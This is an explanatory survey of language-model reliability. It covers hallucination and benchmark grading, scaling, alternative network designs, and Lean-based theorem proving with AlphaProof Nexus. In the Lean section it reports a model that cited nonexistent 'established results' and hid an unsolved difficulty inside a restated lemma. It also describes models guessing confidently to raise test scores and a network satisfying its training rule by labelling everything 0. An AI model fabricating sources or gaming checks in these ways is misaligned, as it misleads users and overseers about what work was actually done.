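The UK's AI Security Institute avoided this problem by counting only tasks within a model's reach, meaning those it had solved in at least two separate runs, and measuring how often it succeeded on them across all its runs. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares three generations each of Claude Opus and GPT-5 on software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and ten models on hacking challenges. Newer models succeeded more often on five of the six benchmarks. The exception was HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions against criteria written by physicians.

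That result shows that newer models find solutions more dependably, but it doesn't show that users can trust their first answer. Models could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. In half of the runs outside the hacking challenges, the model received feedback on whether each submission was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models sometimes reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

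Results on work without an automatic check are mixed. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), 19 models judged the same images six times, with different examples in the prompt, and changed their verdict at least once on 25.7% of images. The rate was 34.8% for GPT-5.4, 31.0% for GPT-5.5 and 36.7% for GPT-5.6 Terra, but 11.4% for Claude Fable 5. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested how well models judge the quality of software requirements. False alarms rose from 20% with GPT-5.1 to 26% with GPT-5.4, while Claude's accuracy mostly improved across generations.

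*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested four generations of OpenAI models on the same 615 questions. From GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4, the average score with partial credit rose from 63.9% to 87.2%. The share of fully complete answers rose faster, from 13.2% to 47.6%, but more than half of GPT-5.4's answers were still incomplete, so users would have needed to check them.

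### Why models invent answers

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state falsehoods fluently and confidently. Hallucination is mainly a failure of predictability, because the false answer looks just like a true one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that pretraining creates these errors and grading preserves them. Most of the team worked at OpenAI.

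"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3, an openly released model, was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three wrong dates in three attempts. A stranger's birthday can't be inferred from patterns in language, so a model can know it only from text that states it.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this 20% share to estimate how often a new question will be about someone whose birthday never appears. Pretraining teaches the model to imitate text that states birthdays, so it answers such a question with a plausible date that is almost always wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model whose probabilities match its data will be wrong on at least about 20% of new birthday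 questions. A larger network doesn't help with facts that the data lack, though more text or a web search can.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses, it scores 70 on average and makes 30 false statements, whereas admitting ignorance would give it a score of 60 with no false statements. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose that tests announce a penalty for wrong answers. With a penalty of one point each, the average score from guessing would fall to 40, while the score from admitting ignorance would stay at 60.

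Other researchers think the problem is inherent to language models. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also argues that a baseline rate of hallucination is unavoidable and that grading then increases it. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program would never hallucinate if it used only a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else.

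The two sides define hallucination differently. Xu and colleagues count any mismatch between a model's output and the truth as a hallucination, which seems to include declining to answer. Their proof means no model can answer everything correctly, but a model could still admit what it doesn't know.

Some errors come from a model's design. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that sees only the previous two words can't choose between "her mind" and "his mind" at the end of a sentence whose subject came much earlier, however much text it trains on. Modern models have subtler limits. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because it reads tokens such as "EEP" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and counted correctly, so longer reasoning solved this problem without a new design.

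Invented answers have become less common. In May 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's new default model, made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance, according to Claimer's *Public evidence library*. In conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, inaccurate claims fell by 37.3%. We can't tell from these relative figures how often the model is still wrong, since a halving could take the rate from 10% to 5% or from 2% to 1%.

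### Which failures scale has reduced

A new generation of models differs from the last in its data and training methods as well as its size, so an improvement between generations may not come from scale. Comparing larger and smaller models tests the effect of scale more directly. Rabanser and colleagues found that larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and less likely to break rules, but that smaller models were often at least as consistent. They suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more between runs. Their consistency measure probably explains some of the difference too, because it counts a model that fails a task every time as consistent.

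More compute at inference time may improve first-try reliability more than a new model generation does. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) examined repeated attempts at a programming task. At the same high reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4.6 met every requirement on the first attempt in 4 of 26 runs and Opus 4.7 in 6 of 24, a difference that could be due to chance. Opus 4.7 made different mistakes in handling its software environment, whereas more reasoning removed such mistakes.

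Scaling in the broad sense, including longer reasoning, has probably helped reduce overconfidence, rule-breaking and failures on checkable tasks that a model is capable of solving. There is much less evidence that it has made models more consistent on open-ended work or better at catching their own mistakes. Models have also improved little at recognising which of their answers are wrong, except in structured settings such as τ-bench. Where a proof or a program can check the answer, users don't have to rely on the model's judgement.

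In *New Paper*, a post about the Princeton study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that unsupervised high-stakes work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stop mattering. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level. If past gains continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but the researchers expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before. If errors were independent, a tenfold cut in the error rate per step would still let agents complete tasks about ten times as long.

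## What counts as a new paradigm, and the neural alternatives

People who doubt that current models will ever be reliable enough often say that AI needs a new paradigm. They mean different things by it, and some of what they ask for has already happened. A paradigm is a field's shared basic method, as opposed to improvements within it. The method behind the leading language models has five parts, and a developer can change any one without changing the others.

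| Part | Usual choice today | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Training recipe | Pretraining, then reinforcement learning | The addition of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks |
| Network design | Transformer | A network with a fixed-size memory |
| What the network predicts | The next token | All the missing tokens at once, or the result of an action |
| Learning during use | None, because the weights stay fixed | Weights that keep changing while the model works |
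| Use of neural networks | The whole system is a neural network | Explicit rules, alone or joined to a network |

Developers adjust the training recipe with every release, so the definition also needs a minimum size of change. A reasonable rule is that a change counts as a new paradigm if it makes possible tasks that the old method couldn't do at any affordable scale, or if it makes the error fall faster as compute grows. A change that makes the same progress cheaper by a fixed factor is an improvement within the old method.

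### The transformer, mixture of experts and reasoning models

The transformer passes this test, although it changed only the network design. Its main predecessor in language processing, the LSTM, reads tokens in order and stores what it has read in a memory of fixed size. A transformer keeps a record of every earlier token, and its attention layers calculate how much each new token should draw on each earlier one. Both networks learn to predict the next token by back-propagation.

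Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of small sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The gap widened because the transformer's error fell faster with scale. By extrapolation, they estimate that switching from LSTMs to transformers cut the compute needed about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and about 350-fold at 2023 levels, though their experiments stopped far below either. Most of the other changes they tested, such as newer activation functions and optimizers, each cut compute less than twofold, and by about the same factor at every scale.

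A mixture-of-experts network is a smaller change. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through every parameter. In a mixture of experts, a router scores many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to the few that score highest. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes a typical case. The M2 model has 229.9 billion parameters and 256 experts per layer, but only eight experts handle any one token, so about 4% of the parameters are active at a time. The model can store a lot without using all of it at every step. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate from earlier research that this doubles efficiency. A fixed doubling would fall short of a new paradigm, but the gain may grow with scale.

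Reasoning models kept the transformer but changed the training recipe. They pass the test because reinforcement learning made it possible to solve some tasks that no affordable amount of extra inference would have solved. By this test, the new paradigm that some people called for in 2023 arrived in 2024.

### State-space and hybrid networks

When attention compares each token with every earlier one, 1,000 tokens need about 500,000 comparisons and 2,000 tokens need about 2 million. State-space networks such as Mamba, and the closely related linear networks, return to a fixed-size memory, so their computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. At each token, the network weakens its existing memory slightly and adds something calculated from the new token. Unlike LSTMs, these networks can process many tokens in parallel during training.

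The weakness of this design is that it forgets. If the memory keeps 90% of its content at each step, a detail has 35% of its original strength after 10 tokens and less than 0.003% after 100. Real networks learn when to keep details and when to let them fade, but a fixed-size memory can still hold only so many. Hybrid networks therefore combine recurrent layers, which use the fixed-size memory, with some attention layers, which can look up any earlier token in the context.

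In one of the best-controlled comparisons, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026, *Olmo Hybrid*) replaced three of every four attention layers in the open 7-billion-parameter transformer Olmo 3 with recurrent layers. The hybrid reached the same MMLU score with 49% fewer training tokens. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, it scored 85.0% at 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9% for Olmo 3.

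They also fitted Hoffmann's formula to smaller versions of both designs. The scaling exponents were statistically indistinguishable, but the hybrid's data coefficient, B, was 83.7 against the transformer's 94.9. With their exponent of 0.22, this 12% difference means the hybrid needs about 1.8 times fewer tokens to reach the same data term. When the exponent is small, reducing the data term takes many more tokens, so a modest improvement in design can save a great deal of data. By the rule above, though, the hybrid improves on the transformer without starting a new paradigm.

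Merrill and colleagues found a difference between architectures that goes beyond efficiency. Suppose a program sets *x* to 1 and then runs 100 lines, each of which changes *x* in a way that depends on its current value. Finding the final value requires working through the lines in order, but a transformer that answers immediately has only a fixed number of layers in which to do so. In tests with small networks, the transformer's accuracy dropped quickly as the number of updates grew, while a purely recurrent network stayed almost perfect. When the task was to look up one item in a long list, the transformer did well and the recurrent network deteriorated. Only the hybrid handled a task that combined both.

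A transformer can get around this limit by writing out its working step by step, as reasoning models do. The hybrid's advantage disappeared in that setting. After training on long reasoning, it was better than Olmo 3 at knowledge questions but scored 55.2% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, against Olmo 3's 57.6%. Merrill and colleagues suspect that post-training data prepared for the transformer didn't suit the hybrid.

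Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, gives a reason to distrust good benchmark scores from purely linear networks. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch at Meta, with up to 8 billion parameters. Some linear networks beat transformers of the same size on an average of 13 standard benchmarks. Allen-Zhu then gave each model about 500 tokens of background text that included a person's birth year, and asked for the year. Every linear network, including those with higher benchmark scores, did worse on this simple task than the transformer of the same size.

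The transformers had trouble too. In a slightly harder test, three sentences gave people's birth years, three more said that other people were born in the same year as one of them, and the model had to combine two sentences to answer. No model reliably beat guessing, which would be right a third of the time. The largest transformers reached about 50% with no background text, but most of their lead over guessing vanished when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of it. These were base models without reinforcement learning, and a model trained to write out the intermediate step might do much better.

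Merrill and colleagues think recurrent layers succeed because a network that can represent more kinds of computation learns more from each token. Allen-Zhu suspects that these elaborate layers mostly mix information between neighbouring tokens. A simple layer that blends each token with the three before it, which Allen-Zhu calls a Canon layer, reduced the training tokens an 8-billion-parameter transformer needed by about 30% and added less than 0.2% to its size. One of the Olmo results fits Allen-Zhu's view better. A version of the recurrent layer that should be worse at tracking changes, according to the theory, scaled about as well as the full one.

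Nvidia has built much larger hybrids. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters that generates text five times as fast as other leading open models at about the same accuracy. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports up to 2.2 times the speed of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with higher accuracy on many tasks. These results are good evidence that hybrids can be fast at scale, but weak evidence that the hybrid design makes them more accurate, because the models being compared also differ in their data and training.

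### Text diffusion

An ordinary language model writes from left to right, one token at a time. *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes two disadvantages of this. Long answers are slow because each token can be generated only after the one before it, and the model can't easily revise its early words.

A text diffusion model starts with a block of blanks. In each pass, the network guesses every blank at once and keeps the most probable guesses, which become context for the next pass. If it keeps 50 tokens per pass, it finishes 1,000 tokens in 20 passes, instead of the 1,000 steps needed to generate one token at a time. Some versions can also replace tokens they filled in earlier. Developers hide random tokens in real text and train the network to restore them. The network is usually a transformer, so the main change is in what it predicts.

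The first scaling study of diffusion language models found that they needed 16 times the compute of left-to-right training to reach the same loss, and studies of other diffusion methods found 20 and 23 times, according to *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026). With the compute exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues measured, a 16-fold disadvantage means a loss about 15% higher at equal compute. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap* itself reports a much smaller gap. It also cites a finding that diffusion eventually overtakes left-to-right training when both repeat the same limited text many times, which would matter if good text ran short.

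Text quality is still the weak point of diffusion language models. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that left-to-right models produced the best samples but were slow. In a small experiment with matched data and hardware, *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that the diffusion model's text was less fluent, though 93.4% of its samples had unique openings, compared with 3.3% for the left-to-right model.

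*How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes text generation several times faster than before, but treats it as an open question whether diffusion can also make models more intelligent. Speed could help indirectly, since a faster model can reason for longer or try more solutions in the same waiting time.

### World models and joint-embedding prediction

LeCun wants a world model that predicts the consequences of actions. His joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts a summary of the next state instead of generating the next frames of a video pixel by pixel, because most of the detail in a video, such as the exact movement of leaves in the background, is unpredictable and doesn't matter.

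1. An encoder turns a camera image into a list of numbers that represents the scene.
2. A predictor takes this list and a proposed action, and estimates the list that will describe the scene after the action.
3. Training compares the estimate with the encoder's list for the scene that actually followed, and reduces the difference.
4. To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal, tries out many sequences of actions in the predictor, and picks the one that should end closest to the goal. It carries out the first part, looks again and replans.

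Step 3 can go wrong if the encoder gives every image the same numbers. The predictor would then always be right, but the system would be useless. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes the usual remedies, which include adding a loss term that penalises representations that don't vary. It calls the planning results so far "promising yet still limited".

Speed is the best-documented advantage here too. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC takes about 16 seconds to plan each action, against about four minutes for a comparable system that generates pixels. *UniJEPA* (2026) compares four recent systems on planning. Their success rates range from 68.9% to 75.8% and their relative speeds from 8 to 48, and the fastest has the lowest success rate. Search through the predictor is still slow. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) replaces it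 with a small network that proposes 32 candidate plans, from which the world model selects the best. This improved both speed and control without retraining the world model.

A robot that fails a quarter of the time is not reliable. These tests also compare world models with one another, so they provide little evidence about LeCun's larger claim that language models are a dead end.

Investors have backed the idea anyway. LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, raised $1.03 billion in seed funding, according to the Financial Express article *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said the company would begin with fundamental research and couldn't promise a product in three months or revenue in six. He also predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise money.

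World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, also raised $1 billion, but the term "world model" covers different kinds of system. *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (O'Brien, 2026) summarises Li's attempt to sort them. Renderers produce convincing scenes, simulators reproduce a world's physical structure so that robots can train in it, and planners predict what a robot should do. Li considers renderers the most commercially viable today but says they can't be trusted to teach robots much. JEPA is a planner, so a renderer's commercial success would not support LeCun's argument.

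### Learning during use

The obvious way to overcome fixed weights is to keep training the model while people use it. But the new training overwrites what the model learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Suppose a network has two weights, both equal to 1. It multiplies each weight by an input and adds the results. It has learned fact A, that the inputs (1, 1) should give 2. A developer now trains it on fact B alone, that the inputs (1, 0) should give 3. Training raises the first weight to 3 and leaves the second unchanged, because its input is 0. The network now gets B right but answers 4 for A. Weights of 3 and −1 would satisfy both facts, and training on both together would find them, but for a large model this means keeping the old data and repeating much of the original training.

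*Nested Learning* (2025) attributes forgetting to limited capacity, since a network has to discard old information to make room for new. The two-weight network had room for both facts, so training order also matters. In response, several recent designs change different parts of a network at different speeds. According to the survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026), the Titans design has a separate memory module that changes with each token the model reads, guided by how surprising the token is. Hope, the design in *Nested Learning*, extends this to several levels, from fast to slow. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) adds phases that consolidate memories. Levels that change less often kept their memories longer but adapted less.

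These designs have to work better than simply putting the new information in the prompt. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tests this by teaching a model 20 facts one after another, checking whether it can still use the earlier ones, and comparing it with the original model when the fact is in its prompt. Prompts and saved notes already work well within a session, as GPT-6 Astra's game results showed. Learning in the weights would be most useful when there is too much information to fit in a prompt. There is little evidence that it makes better general models. *Nested Learning* reports gains for Hope on continual learning and long texts, but says only that it remained "competitive" as a general-purpose network.

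### Small recursive networks

Solving a hard Sudoku takes a long chain of deductions, in which each filled cell makes others solvable. A network that answers in a single pass has to fit the whole chain into its layers. A recursive network applies the same few layers repeatedly to its own draft answer, so it can carry out a long chain with very few parameters.

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) started this line of work. Its network has 27 million parameters and two interacting modules, one low-level and one high-level, each with its own running state (*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, 2026). In *Less is More* (2025), Jolicoeur-Martineau reduced it to a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters. This smaller network scored 45% on the first ARC-AGI test and 8% on the second, above DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with less than 0.01% of their parameters.

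Later work weakened this apparently strong evidence against scale. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) notes that Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.0% and 31.1% on the two tests, well ahead of every recursive network, and takes this as a sign that such reasoning still benefits from scale. Larger models have since nearly solved both tests. The best recursive network in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) scored 59.5% and 11.7%, and a network without recursion was competitive on the first test. Recursion therefore probably wasn't responsible for most of the early success on ARC.

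The recursive networks did far better than the non-recursive one on Sudoku and mazes, and the best solved 98.4% of the Sudoku puzzles. A tiny network can therefore be more accurate than a single-pass network on a narrow puzzle while using much less compute. But it can solve only the kinds of puzzle it trained on, and a short conventional program can solve every Sudoku.

### Why fair comparison is hard

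Hybrids, text diffusion and JEPA planners have mainly proved faster or more efficient than their rivals. None of these studies showed that a new design was more reliable overall, because they compared average scores and did not measure consistency over repeated runs or whether people could predict the failures. Merrill and colleagues also say that they did not examine safety. The best evidence for greater reliability is limited to hybrids on state tracking and long texts, and recursive networks on Sudoku.

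Even average scores are hard to compare, because they depend on how carefully researchers tune each model. Allen-Zhu's ordinary 8-billion-parameter transformer scored 2.5 points higher than Nvidia's transformer trained on the same data with the same budget. Adding Canon layers raised that average by only 0.8 points, about a third of the gain from tuning. *Mamba-3* (2026) reports a 2.2-point lead over transformers at 1.5 billion parameters, but tuning alone can produce a margin of that size. Its tests of tracking a changing state are more persuasive, since Mamba-3 solved them almost perfectly while its predecessor did no better than guessing.

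Small experiments can also hide differences between designs. In Allen-Zhu's earlier work, most differences disappeared with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and became measurable only with ten times the data. A single run at 8 billion parameters cost about $100,000. One of MiniMax's earlier models, which mixed full attention with a kind that needs less compute, appeared to match full attention on four standard benchmarks, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at reasoning that connects several facts.

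MiniMax therefore used full attention in M2, after testing versions in which some layers attended only to recent tokens. On one test of long texts, these versions matched full attention at 32,000 tokens, but at 128,000 they scored 72% and full attention scored 90%. However, VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports that the company's next model will use sparse attention, which takes less computation, and will respond up to 15.6 times as fast.

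Some methods become worthwhile only at large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A mixture of experts might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network in a training run of 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A university team that tested it at the smaller scale would see a 10% efficiency gain and might reasonably drop the idea. The gap between LSTMs and transformers, which grows with scale, is a measured example.

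Davidson asks whether AI could improve itself quickly through better software if its compute stopped growing. In another invented example, a company trains a 2026 model with three times the compute of its 2025 model. Matching it with the old methods would have taken 3.3 times as much compute as the new run. At the 2025 scale, the new methods might have been 2.5 times as efficient as the old ones. Davidson concludes that most of the gain would remain without extra compute. Because these figures are invented, they aren't evidence that he is right, and companies would have to publish real ones to settle the question.

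Scale dependence also weakens the idea that the field must choose between scaling and new designs. If the best new design shows its advantage only in large training runs, the companies with the most compute are most likely to find it.

Chips and software also favour the transformer, because engineers have spent years optimising them for it. MiniMax lists practical problems with kinds of attention that need less computation, including sensitivity to low-precision numbers and poor support for reusing stored results. Merrill and colleagues ran into the first problem with their hybrid, where rounding errors seemed to build up as the recurrent memory updated itself. A setting that fixed this cut the hybrid's speed at 4,000 tokens of context from about 3,000 tokens a second to about 1,500, compared with about 2,200 for the transformer. Later software improvements recovered much of the lost speed.

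Canon layers had a similar history. A simple first implementation slowed the two halves of a training step by 12% and 14%, and a better one cut the slowdown to between 2% and 3%. An early speed test can therefore make a good design look impractical. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* calls this the "hardware lottery", in which an idea wins partly because it suits the available chips, and predicts that diffusion will win it for text generation.

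### Whether breakthroughs narrow research

If alternatives need years of tuning before they can compete, the number of people working on them matters. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, examined 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly the papers' keywords were distributed. It is 0 if every keyword gets equal attention and approaches 1 if a single keyword gets it all. The coefficient had been flat for decades, but rose from 0.26 in 2017, when the transformer was introduced, to 0.33 in 2025. AI's share of computer-science papers rose from 40% to more than 55% over the same period.

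Lu and colleagues also tracked 918,862 changes in researchers' main subfields, and 53.8% of these moves ended in AI. This share is less dramatic than it sounds, because up to half of all moves could have ended in AI even if as many researchers had left the field as entered it. Since every move into AI starts in another subfield, at most 46.2% of the moves were out of AI. Moves into AI therefore outnumbered moves out by at least about 70,000.

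Their strongest claim is that each breakthrough uses up the variety of ideas from which the next one would come. They counted each noun in the abstracts as an idea. They treated a noun as established once it appeared in at least 10 papers in each of two consecutive years, and as dead after three years below that level. The number of active nouns rose after AlexNet and again after the transformer, then fell below the level their fitted curve predicted, more steeply the second time. The count has also begun to bend downwards during the period of large language models, though they say it is too early to be sure.

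Popular AI (2026) points out in *Study of 7.2 million papers* that nouns are a poor stand-in for ideas. "Transformer" and "attention" were both ordinary words long before 2017, so this method could have missed the transformer, the most important new idea in the data. The study also can't separate the effect of the transformer from that of the money and computing power that arrived in the same years, and it leaves out the unpublished work of AI companies, where much of the research on new designs now happens.

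Researchers' attention has narrowed, which could delay a replacement for the transformer if the field turns out to need one. But Lu and colleagues measured what researchers write about, not what transformers can do, so their study can't show that transformers are near a limit. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell fastest in 2026, after eight years of the narrowing they describe.

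## Combining neural networks with symbolic programs

The designs compared so far consist entirely of a neural network. Gary Marcus has long argued for combining neural networks with symbolic programs, which manipulate digits, words or logical formulas by explicit rules. Researchers call this combination neurosymbolic.

A symbolic rule is exact because it depends only on the form of its input. A one-line program that outputs its input copies the binary number 1111 correctly even if nobody has tested it on an odd number, whereas the network in Marcus's copying experiment failed on odd numbers. The rule is brittle for the same reason. If someone types "fifteen" instead of 1111, a program that expects binary digits fails, though a person would understand. Neural networks cope well with unusual phrasing and bad handwriting but can't guarantee a correct answer.

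Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* tested how far a purely symbolic program could get on the ARC puzzles. The program solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, using 30 seconds of CPU time on each. Combined with the network that won the 2025 contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. That was higher than the network's winning score, so the symbolic part seems to have helped, but it was far below the 2026 winner's score.

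### Running code and searching for programs

The simplest way to combine a language model with symbolic programs is to have the model write a short program, then run the program and return the result to the model. To count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", the model only has to recognise a counting question and pass the right word to the program. Brooker (2025), an engineer at Amazon, estimates that a better language model can do a simple counting task without a program, but at about a million times the cost per example.

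A second design uses the model to search for programs. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a program, a computer runs and scores each version, and the better versions become starting points for the next round. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes how AlphaEvolve experiments helped formulate two special cases of an old problem about reconstructing a graph from copies that each lack one point. A separate proof system then proved one of them.

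This kind of search needs a score that rises as a program gets better. A proof is either complete or not, so in a third design the network writes proofs and a program checks them.

### Lean and AlphaProof

Lean is a programming language in which a theorem and its proof are code. Suppose someone wants to prove that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. They assume "P and Q", and Lean displays the remaining goal, "Q and P". The next command splits it into two goals, Q and P, and each follows from the assumption. When no goals remain, a small part of Lean called the kernel checks the whole argument against basic rules of logic. If a step doesn't follow, Lean rejects it and shows which goal is still open.

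Lean began in the early 2010s as a Microsoft tool for verifying software, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. It has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

DeepMind's AlphaProof was the first system to use Lean at the level of an olympiad medallist. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes its 3-billion-parameter transformer, which reads the current state of a proof, suggests next steps and estimates how hard the rest will be. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean and spends most of its effort on the promising branches.

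After pretraining on code and mathematics, AlphaProof's network learned from human-written Lean proofs and then by reinforcement learning. A language model translated about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove. Mistranslated problems were still useful practice, because Lean could check proofs of the resulting statements. This stage took about 80,000 chip-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days.

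AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so a Gemini model generated hundreds of candidate answers and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. A sister system solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days of extra training on variants of the problem, whereas human contestants have nine hours for all six problems.

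### One loop, step by step

AlphaProof Nexus, which Tsoukalas and colleagues built at DeepMind, replaces most of the specialised training with a general-purpose language model.

1. The user supplies a theorem in Lean, with a placeholder called "sorry" where the proof should go.
2. The language model reasons about the problem and edits the file. It can break the theorem into smaller statements, called lemmas, and leave placeholders in them.
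3. Lean compiles the file. If a step fails, the error message goes back to the model, which tries again.
4. If placeholders remain when the session ends, the model adds notes on what it learned, and a new session starts from the annotated file.
5. When no placeholders remain, a separate program confirms that the proof compiles and that the theorem is still the one the user supplied.

A more elaborate version can also send unproved lemmas to AlphaProof. One problem it worked on, open since 1996, came from the list of questions that Paul Erdős and his collaborators left behind. It concerns the sums formed by adding a whole number whose base-3 digits are only 0s and 1s to one whose base-4 digits are only 0s and 1s. The question is whether these sums always cover at least some fixed fraction of the whole numbers, however far one counts.

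The model guessed that the answer was no and outlined a proof. AlphaProof proved every lemma except the one containing the main difficulty. The model rated that lemma too large and split it. One new lemma gave powers of 3 and 4 that nearly coincide, and another showed that the sums leave large gaps near those numbers. After several more rounds of editing, AlphaProof proved all the pieces.

When the system failed, the model often moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. It also cited "established results" that did not exist. A reader might have missed either problem in a proof written in English, but in Lean both left a placeholder, so the proof could not pass as finished.

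### What the loop needs

Suppose a generator has a 1% chance of being right on each independent try, and a perfect checker tests every answer. The chance that 500 tries all fail is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so together they find a correct answer about 99.3% of the time.

The calculation depends heavily on how often the checker accepts incorrect answers. If it accepts 1% of them, 500 tries produce on average five correct answers and about five incorrect ones that pass, and the user can't tell them apart. If it accepts only one incorrect answer in 10,000, about 1% of the accepted answers are wrong.

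The success rate must also be above zero. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the simple loop with two smaller Gemini models on nine Erdős problems that the full system had solved, and neither model solved any.

Attempts also have to be affordable. Each Erdős problem that AlphaProof Nexus solved cost a few hundred dollars, but the full system attempted 353 problems and solved nine. At $300 per attempt, each solution would have cost about $12,000. Failed attempts probably cost more than successful ones, because they ran until they reached a limit.

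In a real loop, the model sees what went wrong in earlier attempts, so its attempts are not independent. *LeanCat* (2025) compared separate attempts with revision on problems in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Gemini 3 Pro solved 8.0% of the problems when it had four separate attempts at each, and 12.0% when it could read Lean's errors and revise. The error messages help mainly with details. *MathAdv* (2026) found that they helped models repair syntax but did not reliably help them fix a wrong strategy. In *VERITAS* (2026), hiding the rejected attempts and their errors reduced the number of theorems proved by four for one model and five for another, from roughly 200 each.

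Finally, the statement being proved has to be right, because a checker confirms only that the proof establishes the statement as written. AlphaProof Nexus's first proofs of two Erdős problems used a reading of "density" that made the questions different from the intended ones. People corrected the statements, and the system solved the corrected versions too. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example. A network must label three images of handwritten digits, and its only training signal is the rule that the first two digits add up to the third. It can satisfy the rule by labelling every image 0.

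People had to read very little to check Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. Volunteers put that statement in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's 17 million lines proved exactly that statement.

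### Results of 2026, with and without the checker

AlphaProof Nexus solved nine Erdős problems in May, two of which had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. The full system used AlphaProof and an evolutionary search like AlphaEvolve's, but the simple loop later solved the same nine problems. The full system was two to five times cheaper than the simple loop on the two hardest problems, but cost roughly twice as much on most of the others.

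Other groups then found that specialised training was unnecessary too. In June, *LEAP* (2026) reported that general-purpose models working with Lean had solved the same nine problems and all 12 from the 2025 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates. By October, an off-the-shelf model in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) had proved 669 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of past Putnam problems, and all six from the 2026 IMO. AlphaProof had scored at most 56.1%, on a subset of PutnamBench.

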